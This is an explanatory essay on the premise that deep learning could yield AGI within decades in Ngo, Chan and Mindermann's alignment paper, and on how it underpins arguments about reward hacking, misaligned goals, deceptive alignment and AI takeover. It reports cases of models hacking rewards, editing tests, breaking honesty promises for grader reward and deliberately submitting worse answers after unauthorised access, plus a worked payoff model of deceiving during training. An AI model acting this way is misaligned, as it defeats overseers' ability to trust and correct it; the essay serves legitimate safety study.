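# The premise that deep learning could produce AGI within decades, in Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's alignment paper

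## The paper and what its opening premise says

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) ask how hard this would be for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with a human breadth of intellectual ability. They open with the premise that AGI may surpass people at many important tasks within years or decades. They then suppose that developers build it with deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. They predict that AGI built this way could exploit flaws in how people reward it, acquire goals that nobody intended, and seek power to reach those goals.

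### The authors and their aim

Richard Ngo worked on AI governance at OpenAI when he wrote the first version of the paper. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast in late 2022, he had earlier been a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team. He had also started a Cambridge doctorate on the analogy between AI development and the evolution of human intelligence, but dropped it after a year. Class slides by Yin and Berklich (2024), which share the paper's title, describe his co-authors. Lawrence Chan evaluates language models at the research organisation METR, and Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

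Before the current generation of AI systems, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had argued that misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with what people want) could threaten civilisation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann think most of that writing relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, while the few pieces about deep learning, including Ngo's own from 2020, were very informal and hardly engaged with the research literature. Nobody had shown whether any version of the old arguments applied to the networks that companies train. The three set out to restate the arguments in the vocabulary of modern machine learning and check them against its findings. Ngo gave 80,000 Hours a more personal reason. When he entered the field, he found "much less clarity about what the problem actually was" than he had expected, and he wanted to explain it to machine-learning researchers.

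### How developers train these systems

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is "deep" if it has many layers. At the start, the weights are more or less random and the outputs are useless. A program measures how wrong an output is, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats this a huge number of times. People don't write the rules that the finished network follows and can't simply read them off the weights.

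Developers first pretrain the network to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, often with images as well. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the data supply the right answers, so people don't need to label anything. To predict well, the network has to learn a good deal of grammar and fact and develop some ability to reason. The result is a foundation model, which can continue almost any text but has no special tendency to do what a user asks.

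Reinforcement learning uses a different signal. The network, which researchers call a policy because it chooses actions, tries an action and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that earned high reward more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. A task like writing a helpful answer has no score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies one. People judge a sample of the model's outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the policy on the reward model's scores, since it can grade far more outputs than people could read. The policy therefore learns from a prediction of human approval, which can differ from what people want.

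### What counts as AGI

Ngo and colleagues define AGI as AI that uses "domain-general cognitive skills", such as reasoning, memory and planning, to perform at human level or better on a wide range of real-world cognitive tasks. Their examples of these tasks are writing software, formulating new scientific theories and running a company.

An endnote in the latest version, from May 2025, narrows this by excluding tasks that require direct physical interaction, but it includes giving people or other machines instructions about physical actions. Being unable to lift a box would therefore not disqualify an AI that could manage a warehouse. The exclusion is deliberate. Ngo told 80,000 Hours that he often hears people dismiss the dangers of AI because it cannot load a dishwasher, and he replied that advanced reasoning and coding may arrive well before the ability to do such chores.

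In the same endnote, the authors limit "general" to the way human intelligence is general, across the kinds of task found in the real world. No system can be general across every possible task, because under the no free lunch theorems, no method of search or learning does better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition of intelligence in 2007 that scores an agent across a distribution of tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The authors mention it but don't adopt it, because they think it "premature to commit to any formal definition". Ngo's original 2022 version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* defended using a loose definition with examples from the history of science. "Energy" was a vague notion in 17th-century physics, as "fitness" was in early 19th-century biology, and both became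 precise later.

That is a fair defence of a concept at an early stage of research, but it makes the premise harder to check. The authors do not list the tasks that make up "a wide range" or specify whether "human level" means an average person or an expert. Two people could therefore agree about every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Three claims of different standing

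The premise contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that AGI "may surpass human capabilities at many critical tasks", and the second is that this could happen "in coming years or decades". The third is that deep learning could produce such AI. It appears in the abstract two sentences after the other two, as the condition "if trained like today's most capable models".

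The word "may" makes the capability and timing claims fairly modest, so someone who gives AGI a one-in-ten chance by 2050 does not contradict them. But the capability claim is stronger than the definition of AGI requires, since a system that only matched people across a wide range of tasks would already be AGI.

Ngo and colleagues give evidence for both. They cite networks that play StarCraft II and Diplomacy at human level. They also cite networks that learn from fewer examples, carry skills from one task to another and reason in several steps, which they treat as signs of growing generality. They infer from the pace of these advances that AGI could arrive within decades. In endnotes, they add expert surveys, forecasts based on computing power, and reasons to think that human brains are far below the upper limit of intelligence.

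For the method claim, the authors instead assume, as "a concrete model", a particular way of building AGI. Developers pretrain a single large foundation model, then fine-tune it (train it further for a purpose) by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks, with rewards that a reward model has learned from human feedback. The reinforcement learning is "model-free", meaning the policy learns directly which actions lead to reward, without a separate component that simulates their consequences. The authors took elements of this method from 2022 systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow.

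In an endnote to the latest version, Ngo and his co-authors give more detail on the design, which is based on one by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The network has several outputs, or "heads". One predicts the next observation. Another, the actor, chooses actions through ordinary language and computer interfaces. A third, the critic, estimates how good the actor's choices are, and these estimates determine which actions are strengthened in training. Besides the rewards learned from people, some may come from fixed rules written by programmers. Training continues until the actor reaches superhuman performance on most of the tasks.

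Ngo, Chan and Mindermann assume that "improvements in architectures, scale, and training tasks" take the policy far beyond the abilities of existing systems, and they do not try to show that those improvements would be enough. In 2022, Ngo called the recipe illustrative and said he expected any such outline to contain many omissions and inaccuracies.

The authors also assume that training ends before deployment, so the deployed system's weights are fixed. They give three reasons. First, developers commonly work this way today. Second, a simplified analysis should cover how things can fail before it covers remedies, and continued training is one possible remedy. Third, continued training would not remove the underlying difficulty, because the world and the policy both keep changing. They mention an experiment in which an agent that never stopped learning was supposed to harvest wood, but it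 chopped down every tree before it learned to leave some to regrow.

It is uncertain how much the argument depends on these details. Ngo and colleagues expect a similar analysis to hold if developers use other techniques, such as reinforcement learning with explicit planning, but they leave those cases outside the paper's scope. They conclude that the dangers may follow "if AGI-level policies are trained using a currently-popular set of techniques". Proof that deep learning can never reach AGI would not refute that conditional claim, but the claim would never apply. A reader could also accept it in full while expecting AGI only in the next century.

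### How the wording changed

The paper began in August 2022 as a report by Ngo alone, written in the first person. Ngo placed AGI "within the coming decades" and wrote that, unless people took serious steps to prevent it, AGIs "will likely use their intelligence to pursue goals which are ...". 80,000 Hours pointed listeners to a December 2022 revision when it published its interview. By then Chan and Mindermann had joined as authors, and the abstract used the phrase "coming decades". Ngo and colleagues kept that phrase in the version they posted on 1 September 2023.

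Ngo and colleagues shortened the horizon over the following months. By 19 March 2024, the online abstract of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* began "In coming years or decades". The second sentence of the abstract begins the same way in the version for ICLR 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Ngo and colleagues kept "within the coming decades" in the introduction to that version, but by May 2025 they had written "years or decades" in both places.

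The authors do not explain why the expected arrival of AGI moved closer. One likely reason is in their endnote on expert surveys, where they point out that the surveys predate ChatGPT and the rapid progress around it. Over the same two years, the claim about danger became more cautious. Ngo had written that AGIs "will likely" pursue undesirable goals, but the three authors wrote that AGIs "could learn to" do so.

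### The charge of speculation

The paper may have been rejected before ICLR accepted it. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review essay on the blog The Violet Hour, reports that the reviewers liked the paper but the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". The essay does not name the venue and is the only source for this story. The essay mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and treats 2024 as the future, so it probably dates from 2023.

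The essayist thought the decision was a mistake but had a related complaint, that the authors should have been more upfront about the theoretical bets they made in generalising from present systems to future ones. The method claim looks like one of those bets, though the authors do label it an assumption.

In a section on what they call pre-formal conjectures, Ngo and colleagues defend making claims about things that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalised. They agree that such claims call for caution but give three reasons for making them. First, neural networks are effectively black boxes, so nobody can verify that they are reliable, and some of the analysis has to be informal. Second, new behaviours can emerge in larger models with little warning. Other researchers had suggested that a better choice of metric makes this emergence look gradual and predictable, but Ngo and colleagues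 reply in an endnote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet predicted such a capability in advance. Third, progress is fast, which leaves less time to deal with severe risks once they appear. They add that developers already use AI to speed up programming and to create new algorithms, training data and chips, and that AI's contribution to progress may grow as models improve.

Only some of these reasons depend on the premise that AGI could arrive within decades. The argument from rapid progress does, because researchers could wait for better theory if AGI were a century away. The opacity of neural networks would justify informal reasoning even then. A reader who doubts the premise will therefore find only part of the defence convincing.

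Ngo had put the case more bluntly in 2022, arguing that evidence about AGI is hard to come by before anyone builds it, so if building it might be catastrophic, people have "no choice" but to reason under uncertainty. The ICLR version is more concessive. The authors describe their contribution as mainly conceptual analysis of existing findings, and they name two measures against vagueness, extensive endnotes and "one specific story for how AGI is developed". That story, which is the method claim, lets them discuss particular rewards and training stages where earlier writers had discussed intelligent agents in the abstract, but it also ties their conclusions to a method that future developers may not follow.

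## How the premise supports the arguments about reward hacking, misaligned goals and power-seeking

Ngo and colleagues argue from the premise in three steps, about flawed rewards, unintended goals and power-seeking. The table splits the last step into three parts because each depends on the premise in a different way.

| Step | What the capability claim adds | What the method claim adds |
|---|---|---|
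| The AI exploits errors in its rewards | Its outputs are too complex for people to judge, and it can predict which exploits they will miss | Its rewards come from fallible judges |
| It acquires goals that nobody intended | It plans over long periods and copes with unfamiliar situations | Training strengthens whatever goals go with high reward |
| It finds power useful for those goals | It can foresee what power would let it do | Nothing |
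| It behaves well in training to protect those goals | It understands its own training and plans beyond it | Low reward would change its goals |
| It takes control from people | It far outperforms people, or runs in vast numbers | Nothing |

The timing claim has no column because none of the steps depends on it. An early date makes the problem more urgent, but an AGI that developers trained this way in 2150 could go wrong for the same reasons. An early date also gives the method claim some indirect support, because developers would have less time to replace today's methods.

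### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a mismatch between the reward and what the designers want. Weak systems already do it. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that people were training to grab a ball with a claw, which learned instead to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp to the people giving the rewards. Language models trained on human feedback often write text that the reward model scores very highly but human raters score badly.

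People noticed these failures, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect such failures to become harder to notice as more capable AI produces long documents, long-term predictions and code that may hide vulnerabilities. For example, a policy that earns reward for new scientific findings might earn the most by falsifying data, and a judge who cannot redo the experiment would reward the false findings.

The premise also adds situational awareness to the argument about reward hacking. This is a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it acts. Ngo and colleagues gave a March 2023 version of GPT-4 two-choice questions about its own construction, such as whether human feedback changes its weights, and it got 85% right. A policy with much more of this ability could behave as intended most of the time and exploit errors only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalising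 the hacks people catch would then also teach the policy which hacks they miss, and people couldn't easily tell whether it had stopped hacking or was only avoiding detection.

A system needs no intelligence to hide unwanted behaviour in a crude way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were evaluating them and to resume it afterwards. An AGI could do the same in situations it had never met, by reasoning about what its supervisors can see.

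Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a real training run moves a model in this direction. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. When it rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one harmless coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the styles were swapped. If each copy then leans towards the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader.

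They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew between the early and late snapshots, whether the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed comparatively little.

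The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

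A model below AGI level can therefore make its honesty depend on what it thinks earns reward. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short, simple tasks, and the beliefs were artificial. It also doesn't show the model choosing moments when nobody would catch it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that comes closer, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ngo and colleagues predicted this behaviour, though Anthropic did find it. The prediction that people will stop finding it still depends on the capability claim.

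The arguments depend more on the outline of the method claim than on its details. Ngo and colleagues assume rewards learned from human feedback, but agents also hack rewards that programmers write by hand. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, goes further and argues that misalignment does not depend on a specific architecture or training method. But his examples, chatbots and game-playing agents, are all deep-learning systems, and he leaves open how far his conclusions extend beyond them.

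### Misaligned goals

A policy that hacks its rewards may have learned only a collection of tricks, but the argument about misaligned goals requires it to have goals. In the ICLR version, Ngo and colleagues set three conditions for planning towards internally-represented goals. The policy must represent outcomes it could influence, represent predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both to choose actions that it expects to bring about the outcomes it favours.

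Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call it an open question how far existing networks plan. They cite some suggestive evidence, including that the chess program AlphaZero learned a concept of "king safety" and that small networks learned to plan routes through unfamiliar places. But they mainly argue that developers who want an AI to run a company will favour designs that can plan, because planning makes efficient use of limited data and is especially useful in long tasks. Anyone who accepts that deep learning could produce AGI has already accepted part of this argument, because the paper's definition of AGI includes planning.

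Ngo and colleagues also expect some of these goals to be broadly scoped, meaning that they apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. They infer that it had learned a general concept of obedience. If skills generalise because they rest on robust concepts, goals that rest on such concepts should generalise too. A broad goal may even be easier to learn, since "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Their other example is that people evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers.

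The blog essayist who reported the paper's rejection found the human example ambiguous because it is the only one available. He could imagine AI systems running Walmart or doing research with goals no more sweeping than those of a capable employee. He grants AGI for the sake of this objection but denies that catastrophe follows. The objection exposes a gap in the argument, because running a company for years is a broadly-scoped goal under the paper's definition, but a policy could pursue it without having a goal of controlling anything else.

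Why would the goals be wrong as well as broad? The authors' rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently it correlates with reward. They give three ways in which an unwanted goal could do so:

- **Consistent errors in the reward.** If supervisors often reward answers that match their own false beliefs, being convincing earns more than being truthful.
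- **Fixation on the feedback mechanism.** A policy may learn to maximise the number that the supervisor records. This could happen even if the reward contained no errors, because tampering with the record can earn high reward under any reward function.
- **Accidental correlations in the tasks.** In a toy experiment, agents had to collect keys to open boxes and earned reward for each box. Keys were scarce in training, so they learned to collect keys, and they went on collecting them in a test where most keys were useless. Many real tasks require resources, so an AGI could come to value resources in the same way.

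Greater ability doesn't correct such goals. If a policy fails because it predicts the world badly, better predictions will help, but a policy with the wrong goal will use them to pursue that goal more competently. It may understand what its designers wanted without adopting that as its goal, because training selects for high reward and, to some extent, for simplicity. The argument depends on the method claim, since all three sources of correlation require a training process that forms goals through reward.

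Højmark and colleagues provide evidence about the feedback mechanism. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the automatic tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues tested these models and the unmodified originals with their procedure using conflicting documents. On short Python tasks, they measured how far the choice between two ways of building a list shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version, compared with 2 and 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the trained models had apparently learned a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

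Here a disposition spread from one exploit to an unrelated choice in a system below AGI level. It falls short of a broadly-scoped goal, because the tasks were small and nothing in them rewarded long-range planning. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, in which training on reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

### The objection to counting goals

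Another common reason for expecting the wrong goals is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out a version in which a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast range of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. According to this argument, without a good reason to expect training to produce one of those compatible goals, we should expect it to produce a different one.

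Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems that pair numbers of up to four digits. Vastly more functions solve those 992 problems but fail on others than solve them all, yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't been trained on. Training evidently favours some solutions over others, so counting the bad solutions does little to predict which one will emerge.

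This is a good reply to a bare counting argument, but Ngo and colleagues mostly argue by naming particular wrong goals and giving reasons why training would favour them. The reply works best against accidental correlations. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. But more varied training would not fix a consistent error in the reward, because the wrong behaviour would get more reward each time.

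Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a distinct inner goal drives an AI's behaviour, and treat talk of goals as a way to describe patterns in what a system does. Dung similarly holds that a chess program has the goal of capturing the queen if that description helps to predict its moves. He still concludes that current AI is sometimes misaligned and that the risk grows with capability. Doubts about inner goals therefore don't rule out ordinary misalignment. They are a stronger objection to the idea that an AI could hide a goal throughout training, which is central to the last step.

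### Power-seeking and deceptive alignment

The last step begins with instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some subgoals, such as gaining money, influencing others and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. The theorem shows that, in many environments, the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power situations. This reasoning applies to any capable planner, whatever method produced it, so this part of the argument depends only on the capability claim, not the method claim.

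A planner does not necessarily want unlimited power. The blog essayist pointed out that an instrumental goal is only as open-ended as the final goal it serves. For example, a good father wants only enough money to look after his children. How much power an AGI would seek therefore depends on how broad its goals are, which the previous step left uncertain.

Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training mainly because that serves a different goal later. Ngo and colleagues give two reasons why a policy might do this. High reward makes people more likely to trust and deploy the policy, and it makes training less likely to change the policy's goals. The first reason would apply to a system built by any method, if people test it before using it. The second requires a training process that changes the policy when reward is low, as gradient descent does by repeatedly making small adjustments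 to the policy's weights.

The authors illustrate this with a diagram from Steinhardt's *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), which compares a short-sighted policy with a far-sighted one. In an example with invented numbers, training lasts 10 steps and deployment lasts 1,000. At each step, the policy chooses between action A, which the designers reward but which adds nothing towards the policy's own goal, and action B, which adds one point towards that goal. After three penalties, training permanently replaces B with A.

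The short-sighted policy takes whatever is best at the current step. It chooses B three times before training corrects it, then chooses A for the other seven training steps and all of deployment, ending with 3 points. The far-sighted policy chooses A throughout training, so training doesn't correct it. It then chooses B 1,000 times in deployment and ends with 1,000 points. Designers comparing the training records would see three mistakes by the short-sighted policy and none by the far-sighted one.

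In Steinhardt's version, the policy can also value later steps less than earlier ones. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, waiting still scores higher in this example, by about 3.5 points to 2.7. At 80% it scores lower, by about 0.5 to 2.4. The break-even point is about 89%, and it would rise to about 97% with 100 training steps. The longer the training, the more weight the policy must give to distant outcomes for deception to be the better strategy, so the argument depends on broadly-scoped goals.

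The far-sighted policy must also know that it is in training, which action the designers reward, and that low reward would change its weights and therefore its goal. It must expect a deployment long enough to make waiting worthwhile, and recognise deployment when it comes.

A language model can use what it has learned to recognise deployment, even though it ordinarily keeps no running memory of its training data. In 2023, Ngo and colleagues showed GPT-4 the opening paragraphs of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and some from 2023, and asked whether each could be part of its pretraining data. It answered correctly every time, often by comparing the article with its cutoff date of September 2021. After they removed all information about dates, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers.

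The test covered only whether a text was newer than the pretraining data. A deceptive policy would have to distinguish later training tasks from real use, which is harder if developers make them look alike. Newer models sometimes recognise artificial tests. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users. But a model can suspect a test more easily than it can be confident that no test is under way.

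### Whether an AGI would deceive

Steinhardt at first found the story "pretty crazy and implausible", because the machine-learning systems of the time were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own training. The capability claim removes that objection but not his other doubts. A truly aligned model would score just as well in training, so the result depends on which solutions training favours. An intended reward is usually simpler than a whole policy, so a system may learn it much earlier than it learns to make long-term plans. Most agents, humans included, don't maximise any explicit reward function. He concluded that the story was unlikely as written, but that networks might develop drives, like human hunger or curiosity, that cause similar problems.

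Others think deceptive alignment is very unlikely. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the chance below 1% even for AI powerful enough to transform the world. Belrose and Pope put the chance that AI spontaneously learns to scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a deceptive policy must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue.

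One commenter replied that anyone who assumes powerful AGI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so it doesn't matter how rare that ability is among possible networks. The commenter accepted that deception takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and the false account it gives, but thought this might matter very little. The reply succeeds on the question of ability, but the premise does not establish that training would give an AGI a hidden goal worth protecting, which is what the two sides disagree about.

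Experiments on models below AGI level have not settled whether deceptive behaviour would arise without researchers training it in. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the calendar date as the cue. The bad behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models, but the researchers had put it there deliberately. The o3 results do not settle the question either, because a model that values reward for its own sake and one that uses reward to protect another goal would look the same in that test.

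### The threat to humanity

To threaten humanity, a power-seeking AI would also have to succeed. Ngo and colleagues argue that it would come into conflict with people, because some kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum and because people would try to disable or correct it. They sketch two ways it could succeed, neither of which depends on deep learning. In one, a few AGIs invent weapons more powerful than any that humans control, which would require abilities far above human level. In the other, people delegate more and more decisions to AI assistants until millions or billions of copies effectively run large organisations. This could happen with AI closer to human level, if people used enough of it.

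Ngo, Chan and Mindermann consider the objection that powerful AGIs would keep treating people well because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. They answer that, at some point, keeping people in good conditions would probably take more resources than it gave the AGIs in return, as happened with horses once machines could do their work.

An AGI that only matched people could not carry out the weapons scenario. Ngo and colleagues argue that AGIs could surpass people through recursive self-improvement. Once AGIs automate the work of building better AGIs, they write, progress will "likely speed up significantly". The essayist thought "likely" was too strong, since improvements might run into diminishing returns. In that case, AGIs could still gain power gradually, depending on how much control people chose to hand over.

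## The case that deep learning could reach AGI within decades

The evidence that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give for the premise amounts to four arguments, which support different parts of it.

### Growing generality

AGI requires breadth, so a chess program can beat every human player without being any closer to AGI. Ngo and colleagues therefore give more weight to signs that neural networks were becoming less specialised, and less to victories at games.

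One sign was learning from few examples. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt a new task after a user put a handful of examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Another sign was transfer between tasks. DeepMind trained agents on a vast range of games in a simulated world, and they could then play games they had not trained on. Networks had also begun to reason in several steps. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, solved school maths problems by writing out the intermediate steps.

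These results support the method claim because nobody designed a separate mechanism for each skill. Developers kept the same broad approach, used more data and computation, and got broader abilities. If that continues, AGI could come from improving known methods. In 2022 the argument had an obvious weakness, because the signs came from different systems, none of which could do a whole job. Single models now show all of these abilities, and some have proved open mathematical conjectures. But we can't tell from the trend how far it will go, and the abilities still missing may be harder to get this way.

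### What researchers expected

In surveys published by Grace and colleagues in 2018 and Stein-Perlman and colleagues in 2022, machine-learning researchers gave median dates of 2061 and 2059, respectively, for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. Ngo and colleagues cite the surveys as a sign that leading researchers take AGI seriously, and add that some respondents expected such AI much sooner or much later.

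Ngo, Chan and Mindermann seem to have been unsure how much weight to give the surveys. They cited the surveys in the introduction in December 2022 but left them out of the ICLR version. An endnote in that version begins "Other forecasters arrive at similar conclusions", although the text no longer mentions any earlier forecasters. By May 2025 they had put the surveys back, but only in the endnote, where they also point out that major research organisations aim to build AGI, citing OpenAI and DeepMind.

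*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, more than a decade earlier than in the previous year's survey. But when asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, researchers gave a median answer of 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The surveys are decent evidence that many experts think human-level AI is possible within decades, but not of which decade to expect it. They also don't test the claim that deep learning could produce it, because the questions covered AI of any kind.

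### Cotra's forecast from brain-scale computation

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that concerns deep learning. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in its guide to the forecast that a model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

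Cotra used the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, and the main estimate has four steps:

1. **Speed.** A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Artificial networks are probably less efficient, so Cotra allowed ten times as many, or 10^16, for each "subjective second". This is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second.
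2. **Size.** Networks that perform more operations usually have more weights. At the ratio typical of existing networks, a model this fast would have about 3 × 10^14 weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. **Number of examples.** Larger networks need more training examples. Extrapolating from existing networks, Cotra estimated that the number grows a little more slowly than the number of weights.
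4. **Length of each example.** This is the "effective horizon", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word, but months for learning a profession.

The computation needed for training is then:

operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

With a horizon of about nine hours (3 × 10^4 seconds) and roughly 10^14 examples, the total is 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14, or 3 × 10^34 operations.

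The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It could be short if a model can learn most of what is needed by predicting what happens next. A short horizon may also be enough because people can judge a single action without waiting years for the outcome, and a long decision can often be split into short steps of reasoning. But evolution may have shaped some human abilities, such as learning a new skill quickly, over whole lifetimes. Training a network in those abilities could require examples that each last months or years.

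Cotra therefore split the main estimate into three ranges of horizon, added three other comparisons with biology, and gave each a probability of being the right guide:

| Comparison | Median operations needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network as fast as a brain, with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
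| Brain-scale network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-scale network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra thought developers were unlikely to need more computation than the evolutionary figure, because natural selection is wasteful and neural networks had already matched some evolved abilities with far less computation. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar took about 10^23 operations to train, fewer than the world's animal brains performed in a single second of evolutionary history. If developers were no more efficient than evolution, that much computation should have produced a program about as capable as a tiny jellyfish.

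In the last part of the forecast, as Epoch AI explains, Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these assumptions gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

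The biological anchors method goes further than the surveys because it describes a route by which deep learning could reach AGI. That route assumes that computation is the main obstacle. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised, but he still finds the method very useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive, rather than for naming a year.

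### A rough check against the models of 2026

Cotra's totals assume the algorithms of 2020. To compare a 2026 model with them, we have to multiply its training computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency increases by a factor of 6^6, or about 47,000, in six years, so matching a 10^26-operation training run from 2026 with 2020 algorithms would take about 5 × 10^30 operations.

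That is half of Cotra's median for the shortest horizons, but about 6,000 times less than the 3 × 10^34 for the medium horizon, which Cotra considered most likely. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would close that gap in about five years, even if training runs grew no larger.

The result depends heavily on the rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, gives a threefold yearly gain, using data from Epoch AI. At that rate, 10^26 operations would be equivalent to only about 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms, and algorithmic progress alone would take about twelve years to close the gap.

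The comparison also leaves a lot out. Kaplan's figure is an upper limit for most Claude models, and other developers may have trained larger ones. It covers only training, not the computation models use when they reason at length about a problem. Efficiency gains on today's benchmarks may not carry over to skills that take months to learn. Most importantly, nobody has measured how much computation AGI would require, and Cotra's comparisons span 13 orders of magnitude. Still, the comparison does show that developers have come within range of the lower estimates much sooner than Cotra expected.

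The main reason is the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not directly optimise for it, and admitted spending less time on this part than on any other. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%. Combined with growth in computation, this meant that efficiency-adjusted resources for training AI grew nearly elevenfold a year, rather than the less than fourfold she had expected.

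Cotra had already moved the median to 2040 by 2022. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of the model by Tom Davidson and got an AGI date of 2030. This date is close to current opinion, but that is only weak confirmation because the calculation still depends on a guess about how much computation is enough. The result does suggest that the original forecast was too late.

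### Whether human ability is a ceiling

The capability claim is that AI may surpass people, not only match them. In support, Ngo and colleagues argue that human brains are unlikely to be near an upper limit on general intelligence. Biology tightly restricts their size, speed and structure. People can hold only a few things in working memory, and evolution adapted them to ancestral surroundings, not to programming or running a business. As a group, AI systems also have the advantages that they can exchange information much faster than people can and that developers can run many copies. If AGIs were much cheaper than human workers, companies and governments could deploy more of them than the billions of people now working.

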